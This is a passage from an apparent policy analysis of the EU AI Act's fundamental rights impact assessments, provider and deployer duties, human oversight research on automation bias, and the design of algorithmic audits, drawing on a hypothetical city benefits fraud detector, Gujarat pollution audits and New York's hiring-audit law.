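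The Act mostly requires outside testing for systems whose users don't have to write a FRIA. For example, a notified body may examine the AI in a medical device, but Article 27 doesn't require an assessment from the hospital that uses it. The fraud detector needs no such examination, so it goes into service after only the company's check of its own work and the city's assessment of its own plan, with no outside body to catch what both missed.

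The 2026 amendments make clear that a manufacturer of a regulated product does not have to bring in an outside body merely because the product contains high-risk AI. If the law on that kind of product lets manufacturers check their own work, they can still do so, provided they have followed official standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Bodies that already test such products may also assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. These changes ease a shortage of testers but do not help benefit claimants, because the Act never required an outsider to test the system used on them.

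### AI inside very large platforms

The EU has a stricter model for the biggest online services. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online intermediaries, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess at least once a year how their services might spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. They must then take steps to reduce those risks. An independent auditor checks each company's compliance every year. The company sends the reports to the Commission and publishes them, though it can remove confidential passages.

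When one of these services contains an AI system, such as a chatbot that answers search queries, the DSA's risk assessments, risk-reducing measures and audits are the "first point of entry" for assessing that system, according to the preamble to the 2026 amending regulation. The preamble guides interpretation but does not itself impose duties. The aim is to avoid examining the same system twice, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

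This removes no requirement for most such systems, because a search chatbot is not normally an Annex III use and its operator would never have owed a FRIA. But a DSA assessment covers a whole service, so the AI may get only a few pages. The officials who enforce the DSA may ask the AI Office for its opinion but are not required to. Officials can use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Anyone can read the published reports, but the internal documents that explain them could be unavailable for enforcing the other law.

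The three kinds of assessment compare as follows:

| | FRIA | DPIA | DSA risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it go to a regulator? | Yes, with a narrow exemption | Automatically only if a high risk remains | Yes |
| Must the regulator answer? | No | Yes, if it is consulted and thinks the plan would break the GDPR | No |
| Must an independent auditor be involved? | No | No | Yes, every year |
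| What must become public? | A summary, from most public authorities | Nothing under the GDPR; a summary where a public authority registers a high-risk AI system | The report, without confidential passages |

### Participation, publication and paperwork

Consumer and civil rights groups want Article 27 strengthened. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards". CECU calls for active public participation in FRIAs and for transparency that would help outsiders see whether anyone enforces them.

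At present the Act only suggests, in Recital 96 of its preamble, that deployers involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations in the assessment. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint, builds on that recital and outlines a participatory procedure for deployers. The GDPR goes slightly further by requiring an organisation writing a DPIA to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

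Amsterdam offers some evidence for both demands. Consulting benefit recipients led the city to change the model. Reporters could check the city's claims because they had the full records, and a two-paragraph summary in a database would not have been enough for that.

One argument for less paperwork is that it burdens organisations that have done nothing wrong. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. A town that buys one system may have to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and a database entry, all describing the same software and people. Article 27 originally said only that the FRIA should "complement" the DPIA. Since the amendment, the town can copy the relevant parts of the DPIA into the FRIA or refer to them.

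That seems a fair way to save work, because the FRIA must still cover all six headings. But the market surveillance authority will not normally have the DPIA, so it would learn very little from a form full of cross-references until it asked for the DPIA. The final template could solve this by requiring deployers to attach any DPIA passage they rely on.

Publishing a full FRIA could also show fraudsters which claims the software tends to miss, reveal a company's trade secrets, and lead officials who expect hostile readers to write more guardedly. These are reasons to black out some passages, but weak reasons to keep the whole document private, and the DSA already allows platforms to publish with confidential material removed. Since the deployer has to write the FRIA anyway, publishing it would add little work. Consultation takes more time and money, and requiring it for every system would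 probably produce many token meetings. It is easier to defend for systems like the fraud detector, where a mistake can leave people unable to pay their rent.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) takes a position between the two camps. Its director, Sirpa Rautio, welcomed simpler rules, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights", in the press release for the agency's study of high-risk AI (FRA, 2025). The agency also wants well-resourced oversight, without which the extra material in a longer FRIA would go unread.

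National parliaments may be able to add to the Act's assessment requirements without waiting for the EU. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard, so member states can demand stricter scrutiny before public bodies use a system. The Act's rules for providers, by contrast, are the same in every member state so that products can cross borders freely. If that reading is right, a country could not add requirements to the company's product, but it could make the benefits office consult claimants, publish its whole FRIA, and wait for the authority's answer before scoring any claims.

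## Who should bear which duties?

A country that wanted more from the invented city than Article 27 requires could choose among three kinds of duty. It could make the benefits office follow a process, such as assessing the risks and documenting its decisions. It could set a measurable standard, such as a maximum rate of false flags. Or it could hold the city liable for harm, whatever steps the city had taken to avoid it. An enforcer would have to prove something different for each. The AI Act relies mainly on process duties and divides them between the provider, which knows the system, and the deployer, which knows the office and the people it serves. It also relies on someone in that office to catch the system's mistakes, and experiments suggest people are not very good at this.

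### Process, standard or result

Legislators faced the same choice long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection that require a firm to plan how it will meet a public goal but let it choose the methods. The paper compares these rules with two more traditional types: technology-based rules, which prescribe a technique, such as a particular chimney filter, and performance-based rules, which prescribe a result the regulator can measure, such as a limit on soot emissions.

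The choice depends largely on how well the regulator can measure results and how alike the firms are. If the firms are alike, one technique may suit them all. If results are easy to measure, the regulator can set a limit and let each firm decide how to meet it. Planning rules make most sense where firms differ and results are hard to measure. For example, a food inspector cannot test every sandwich for bacteria, and a cannery works differently from a bakery, so the law may require each plant to identify where contamination could get in and to guard those points.

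High-risk AI mostly fits that description. The systems do jobs as different as marking exams and assessing asylum claims, and there is no unit for measuring damage to the right to a fair trial. The AI Act prescribes a technique in one place. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, if the match comes from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Article 15 comes close to a performance standard by requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no figure, and the provider declares the level itself.

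A numerical standard would be more practical for the city's product than for high-risk AI in general. Fraud detectors for housing benefit do much the same job in every city, and past investigations show which claims were honest. Suppose an authority ruled that a system may flag at most 2 per cent of honest claimants. The city's product flags 5 per cent. An inspector who ran it on 400 honest claims would expect about 20 false flags, against eight from a system that only just complied, and chance would rarely produce so wide a gap. (The sample would have to include claims that officials had investigated at random, because otherwise the city learns the truth only about claims that already looked suspicious.)

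This stops working with small groups. If the records contained only 50 honest claimants on weekly pay, the inspector would be comparing one expected false flag with two or three, and could conclude nothing from the difference. The authority would also have to choose the right measure. A minimum of 95 per cent overall accuracy would be useless, because a program that never flagged anyone would classify 98 per cent of the city's claims correctly.

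Liability for harm does not require choosing a measure in advance. The woman who went eleven weeks without housing benefit would have to show that the city owed her the money and that the system's flag caused the delay, but she would not have to show that the FRIA was flawed. Civil liability law determines whether she must also prove that someone was careless. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, took a middle course by requiring reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

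| Kind of duty | Example for the city | What an enforcer must show | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Write a FRIA and update it | The document is missing, incomplete or plainly at odds with the facts | A complete plan that does not work |
| Measurable standard | Flag at most 2 per cent of honest claimants | The system exceeds the limit in a fair test | Harm outside the measure, such as long delays |
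| Result | Compensate people whose payments it wrongly stops | Someone suffered harm and the system caused it | Harm that nobody reports or can trace |

Process duties are easiest to enforce when an organisation has done nothing and hardest when it has done something badly. Coglianese and Lazer say it is ambiguous what counts as "good management", so an inspector who thinks a risk analysis is shallow has to argue about what good management requires. In an earlier working paper, also called *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) observe that such rules move discretion from the regulator to the regulated firm, and Selbst worries about what companies do with that discretion.

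A written plan can still help prove other things. If the benefits office promised that an official would review every flag, and its records show the official confirming 40 flags in an hour, an inspector can hold the city to that promise, but only by returning after the plan is filed. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators using planning rules have to step in at several stages of production, which makes these rules more demanding to supervise than they look.

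### What the company knows and what the city knows

Articles 16 and 26 of the AI Act divide duties between providers and deployers, roughly by what each knows and controls. Both articles will apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2027.

| | The company (provider, Article 16) | The city (deployer, Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test the system, document it and complete the conformity assessment | Appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
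| Data | Meet quality standards for training and test data | Make sure the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, where it controls them |
| During use | Correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it on finding a serious risk |
| Records | Keep the technical documentation, and any logs it controls | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
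| People affected | Design the system so that a person can oversee it | Tell claimants that it uses the system on them |

Because the city must follow the instructions for use, the company writes part of the city's legal duty. An authority can check whether the city complied if the instructions call for at least 30 minutes on each flag and a monthly count of false flags by type of income, but it has very little to check if they only recommend "appropriate review". The company also has a reason to write instructions so demanding that no real office could follow them, since it could then blame the city for any failure, and an authority that examines only the city would miss this.

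Neither the company nor the city would probably have caught, on its own, the software update that began to flag people on weekly pay. The company must monitor its product after sale, but only the city knows how its investigations ended. The city must also monitor the product, but it relies on the company's instructions to do so. The law therefore depends on the two sharing information with each other. A contract requiring the city to send the company its investigation results each month would help more here than a longer assessment from either party.

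Roles can also change after the sale. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, changes it substantially, or starts using a system that wasn't high-risk for a high-risk purpose. Suppose the city had instead bought a general tool for sorting letters, then started using it to rank claims by suspicion of fraud. The city would become the provider and take on every duty in the middle column of the table, including a conformity assessment for software it did not build.

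It could not do that without help from the original company. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation spells out what the company must give a new provider, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original Act already required cooperation in general terms. The list makes a refusal to cooperate easier to prove, because an authority can ask whether the company disclosed a particular known failure.

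The company owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception exists for a fair reason, since a firm that sells letter-sorting software should not have to open its files when a customer ignores a plain warning. But the warning takes only one sentence, so many sellers will presumably put it in every contract. The city would still become the provider, with all of a provider's duties, but it would not get the company's documents. Without them it could hardly complete a conformity assessment, so it could not lawfully use the tool on claims. The exception then works as a ban on the new use, but only if an authority finds out about that use.

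The rule on substantial changes could discourage the city from fixing faults itself. If the city retrained the fraud detector to stop it flagging people on weekly pay, and the company had not planned for such a change in its conformity assessment, the city might become the provider, a burden it would avoid by leaving the fault alone. The sensible course is to make the company do the repair, which is another reason to settle in the contract who fixes what, and how soon.

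A provider and the firms that supply models, tools or components for its system must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider will receive. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A written agreement gives the enforcer a document to check, although a small company may have to accept whatever terms a large model developer offers. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, gives such a company somewhat more to rely on. Developers that sign it promise businesses building on their models that they will answer requests for necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

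The amendments let smaller providers submit their technical documentation on a simplified form and scale their quality management to their size. The regulation still requires the same rigour and level of protection from them. That requirement matters for a benefits system because a company with 20 employees can sell a product that scores as many claims as one from a company with 20,000.

### Who is responsible inside the company

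A duty on "the company" may end up with nobody in particular. For providers of high-risk systems, Article 17 requires a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, but it does not say how to divide them. The code of practice is more specific about the most powerful general-purpose models, those that could cause harm on a very large scale, for example by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. In its Commitment 8, signatories promise to allocate four responsibilities for these risks:

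| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would usually hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping to manage the risks, checking how well the company does so, and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
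| Assurance | Telling the board or council whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

A head of product who wants to launch in March should have to manage the risks of the launch, since that person controls the work. But that person also has a conflict of interest, so someone else should also judge whether the risks are acceptable. A small company may assign oversight to a single board member. All signatories must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

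Commitment 8 also covers what the code calls a healthy risk culture. Possible signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and the absence of retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. A company need not show all of them.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8 and provides a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities, the part it considers most in need of clarification. A checklist will help an official establish whether a chief risk officer exists, whom that officer reports to and how many staff the officer has. It is much harder to establish whether the officer's objection would delay a launch. Commitment 8 does not give the officer a veto, and outside assurance is required only "as appropriate".

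None of this applies to the city. Its FRIA must describe the internal governance that would apply if a risk materialised, but the benefits director alone can own the project, judge its risks and sign the assessment. The city could adopt the code's scheme quite easily, though. The director would keep ownership, a risk officer outside the benefits office would monitor the risks, the city's internal auditors would report on whether the arrangement worked, and a council committee would oversee it.

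### The duty of human oversight

The most specific safeguard in the city's FRIA is the official who reviews every flag. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the company to design the system so that the official can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the city to choose someone suitable for the role.

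The 2026 amendments did not change these two articles but weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An authority seeking to prove that the city's reviewer lacked the necessary training will therefore have to rely on Article 26.

The reviewer's task is difficult because more than three-quarters of the flagged claims are honest. The reviewer must disagree with the system about those claims and still agree with it about the rest.

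Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, doubts that people can reliably oversee algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that people cannot perform the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the promise of oversight makes governments more comfortable using faulty or controversial systems.

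Green argues that the usual remedies do not fix the policies. Officials who may overrule an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations of its output do not reliably help them spot errors, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Working conditions add to the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on reviewers who have a tight schedule and many cases to get through. When something goes wrong, the reviewer can be blamed instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

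In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the Polytechnic University of Valencia tested part of this argument on people who make such decisions for a living. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, the "applicants", add up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. The applicants also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict from personal characteristics who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out.

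In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. Some had no AI, and the rest saw grades from either a fair or a generic model. The researchers told those with AI whether it took gender and nationality into account, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the person they chose performed better.

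| Help from AI | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | The bias disappeared | The bias did not fall |
| Generic model, which favoured men and Germans | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. This weak influence was still enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. A reviewer can therefore disagree with a system often and still pass on its bias.

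The experiment has limits as a test of the AI Act. Choosing between two rows of characteristics for a few euros is very different from deciding on someone's rent. The incentives also worked against fairness, because the generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (about 91 per cent against 85), and most participants would have earned more by following either model. But employers often create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy design team, concludes that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

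A newer American experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), found much stronger obedience. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time. The two studies differ too much in their tasks and participants to show how often a real reviewer would follow a machine's recommendation. But both found that a biased system can make people's decisions more biased.

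### Making the reviewer useful

Human review may be worth having for reasons other than catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the Act's oversight rules, includes accountability and empathy in fairness, along with freedom from bias. A claimant can explain to an official, but not to an automated scoring system, that her wages vary because her shifts do. But this helps her only if the official contacts her before the payment stops, which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires.

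The professionals in the European experiment wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues propose both, along with regular checks of overrides and final outcomes for bias. They also suggest that people concentrate on the factors that only a person can judge. In the American study, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13 per cent more likely to pick applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. The test is inexpensive, but the gain is modest and may be short-lived.

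The AI Act divides duties for human oversight unequally between the provider and the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider must make reviewers aware of automation bias, though its causes often lie in the deployer's workplace. Whether reviewers are aware of the bias is also nearly impossible to prove or disprove. They propose that the Act's technical standards draw on research into how people work with AI and hold both the provider and the deployer accountable.

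Green would go further and shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve that justification. Article 27 requires much less, since the city only has to describe its oversight. A national law could also require the evidence, if member states are free to demand more of their public bodies.

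The city could gather the evidence easily. At 45 minutes a claim, reviewing 49 flags takes almost 37 hours, which is too much for one official with other duties to do properly. The director could have worked that out before signing the FRIA. The office could also mix in old claims that it knows to be honest and count how many the official clears. If the official clears only one in ten, the review does little to protect honest claimants.

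An authority could turn that count into a measurable standard, such as requiring reviewers to clear at least nine out of ten honest claimants before any payment stops. The duty would have to fall on the city as an employer. The official can read each file carefully, but only the director can hire a second reviewer, and only the company can reduce false flags.

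## What makes an audit able to find what an assessment missed?

An audit can find what an impact assessment missed if the auditor tests against a definite standard, sees records of real decisions, does not depend on the organisation's goodwill, and reports to someone who will act on the result. Few AI audits meet all these conditions. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software, which began in July 2023, have mostly shown how easily employers can satisfy or sidestep a loosely designed requirement. The best evidence on how to design a better requirement comes from factories in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors.

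### Who does the checking

The invented benefits office could test its own reviewer by mixing old, honest claims in with the new ones. But if the director runs the test, the director also decides whether to tell anyone the result. Audits fall into three broad kinds, depending on who conducts them and who pays:

- Internal audit: the organisation's own staff examine its systems. The city's internal auditors, for example, could test the fraud detector.
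- Contracted audit: an outside firm does the work, but the organisation under examination chooses and pays the firm.
- Independent outside audit: the auditor owes neither the job nor the fee to that organisation. A regulator's inspectors qualify, and so does a private firm that the regulator assigns and pays.

The usual labels blur this difference. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outsider Oversight* that auditors speak of first-party, second-party and third-party audits, and that a consultant whom a company hires to examine it often counts as a third party. By that convention, Facebook's 2018 report on Myanmar was third-party work, although Facebook hired the consultants itself. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may work no differently from one the company does alone if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may look at, and faces few consequences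 afterwards.

HireVue, which sells software for interviewing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation for one of HireVue's assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models. People who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### Something definite to test

An auditor needs criteria that lead to a clear verdict. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on their work at the algorithm-auditing firm BABL AI and treat this as the main difference between an audit and an impact assessment. An assessment can end with just a ranked list of risks. Two competent auditors with the same records should agree on whether the city's product meets a criterion such as "the system flags at most 2 per cent of honest claimants in each income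 group", whereas "the system treats claimants fairly" is too vague to test.

Raji and colleagues suggest taking audit criteria from existing law. An auditor could ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the American Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. Loose standards let companies shop around for an auditor with a convenient interpretation. But if standards are very detailed, auditors may follow a checklist instead of using their judgement.

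A company can also use a narrow result to deflect a wider complaint. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy for all demographic groups, measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. That result had no bearing on whether the company had lawfully collected photographs of people's faces, which several legal actions disputed.

American auditors of hiring software often use the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.8, or four-fifths. Regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that the tool may disadvantage a group, but this is a rule of thumb and does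 not settle whether the employer has broken the law.

### How many cases are enough?

Two hundred applicants are too few to show much. Even if the software treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap of ten or more about one time in six.

Suppose a tool really does select 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, which is also a ratio of 0.8. An auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (statisticians call this the power of the test) and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

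n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.30 and 0.24, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.3924 ÷ 0.0036, or about 855 men and 855 women. With only 100 of each, the auditor would have roughly a 16 per cent chance of detecting the gap. A small audit that finds no significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that the tool is fair.

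This is harder when the group is a small minority. If a group makes up 2 per cent of applicants, an auditor needs about 43,000 applications to find 855 of its members. If the comparison group is very large, a little over 400 members are enough, but finding them still takes more than 20,000 applications. A single employer will rarely have that many, so the auditor has to combine data from several years or several employers, and can then miss a problem that affects only one of them.

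### What the auditor gets to see

The kind of access matters as much as the number of cases. For the invented city's fraud detector, an auditor might get one or more of the following:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit made-up claims and change one detail, such as weekly instead of monthly pay | Whether that detail changes the score | How often real claimants suffer from it, and whether officials correct it |
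| Model internals | Inspect the code, the variables and the weight the model gives them | Why the score changes, including variables that act as a substitute for ethnicity | How the benefits office uses the scores |
| Records of data and decisions | Compare scores with the results of investigations, and read the logs of human review | Wrongful flags in each group, when they increased, and how long the official spent on each | The truth about claims that nobody investigated |

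An auditor limited to queries would find the fault in the autumn update only if they thought to vary how often claimants are paid. Looking inside the model might help, but complex models can be very hard to interpret. With the records, the auditor could compare honest claimants before and after the update and see that the office had begun to suspect more of those paid weekly. The records would also show whether the reviewing official was clearing anyone.

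But an auditor can use those records only if the city has kept them. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so an auditor who comes once a year may find that the city has lawfully deleted the logs from before the update. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "auditability" for the documentation, traceable data and logs that make an outside examination possible. It reports that developers often see keeping such records as time-consuming and optional.

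Companies often refuse access to protect trade secrets, but Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 audit systems in other fields, including nursing homes, organic food and company accounts, and found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information. An intermediary can help auditors test a system without seeing its design. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition by having companies run their models through a special interface. This resembles query-only access, but NIST uses its own photographs and tests on a large scale.

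An auditor with good access can still miss a problem by not testing for it. For years NIST did not measure whether the results of its face recognition tests differed by race. It began to do so after outside researchers published the Gender Shades study. NIST then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white people.

Outsiders without permission have a harder time. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements. Invited auditors can have trouble too. When the accounting firm PwC inspected factories, managers screened the documents and interviews beforehand, and the audits missed major violations. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients considered them cleaner during inspection periods. A software company could similarly give the auditor a different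 version of its software, or cases chosen to make it look good. An auditor should therefore confirm that the version being tested is the one in use, and choose the cases without the company's help.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the readings. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave them only a cursory review.

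With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
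- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. The typical repeat visit, or back-check, came ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

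Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits wrongly reported that pollution was below the legal limit, and many of these readings were only just below it. For airborne particles, 59 per cent of plants broke the limit, but standard audits reported only 7 per cent doing so, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013).

The changes made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Since March 2015 the regulator has used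 software to assign auditors at random across the state.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so their experiment does not show which mattered most, but they did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also explain why the changes support one another. An auditor assigned at random still has to cut corners if the fee is too low, and without back-checks a plant can bribe a well-paid auditor.

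### From chimneys to software

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI, although Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Researchers have found similar behaviour in very different businesses. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which car owners with a choice of emissions testers preferred lenient ones. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

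The measurements carry over less well to AI audits. A Gujarati factory had a legal limit for each pollutant, and two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. Two AI auditors may choose different measures, and the law sets no limit for most of them. Without agreed criteria, a regulator that repeated part of an AI audit could not tell whether the first auditor had been dishonest or had just chosen a different measure.

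Back-checks could be easier for software than for emissions. Emissions vary from day to day, but a second auditor can usually run the same version of a scoring system on the same cases and get the same scores. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because someone who understands credit scoring may know very little about asylum decisions.

Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity, and it used its powers surprisingly often when it had evidence. Factory owners therefore had good reason to fear an accurate report. The owner of an AI system has much less to fear if the law requires an audit but permits any result.

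### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates that they use the tool. The employer finds and hires the auditor, and the law sets no minimum ratio, so it permits any result.

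In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report these counts:

| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
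| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These counts do not mean that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, and two could use the same product but only one would need an audit. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

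Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 does not penalize a low ratio, but a rejected candidate's lawyer could use one in a discrimination case. An employer with a bad result may therefore decide it is safer to withhold the audit.

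Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53 per cent. The researchers also found serious weaknesses in the audits.

One was missing data. In 83 per cent of audits, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 20 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 120 women, or 33 per cent. If it advanced them, it selected 60 of 120, or 50 per cent. With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could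 have been below 0.8. This assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28 per cent.

Some audits used "test data" instead of data from real applicants. Local Law 144 allows this when an employer has too little historical data, and one auditor used a random number generator to invent the scores. Employers can also pool their data, so a company's published audit may cover few or none of its own candidates. The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. There is a statistical reason for this, since comparisons involving very small groups are unreliable, but in practice employers often reported nothing about Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

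### When nobody checks the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to catch failures like these. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

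The department mostly waited for complaints, but few could have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent were misrouted. The department also did not use its workbook for judging possible violations or consult the city technology office available to it. Job seekers were unlikely to complain anyway, since a candidate who receives no notice does not know that software was used in the decision.

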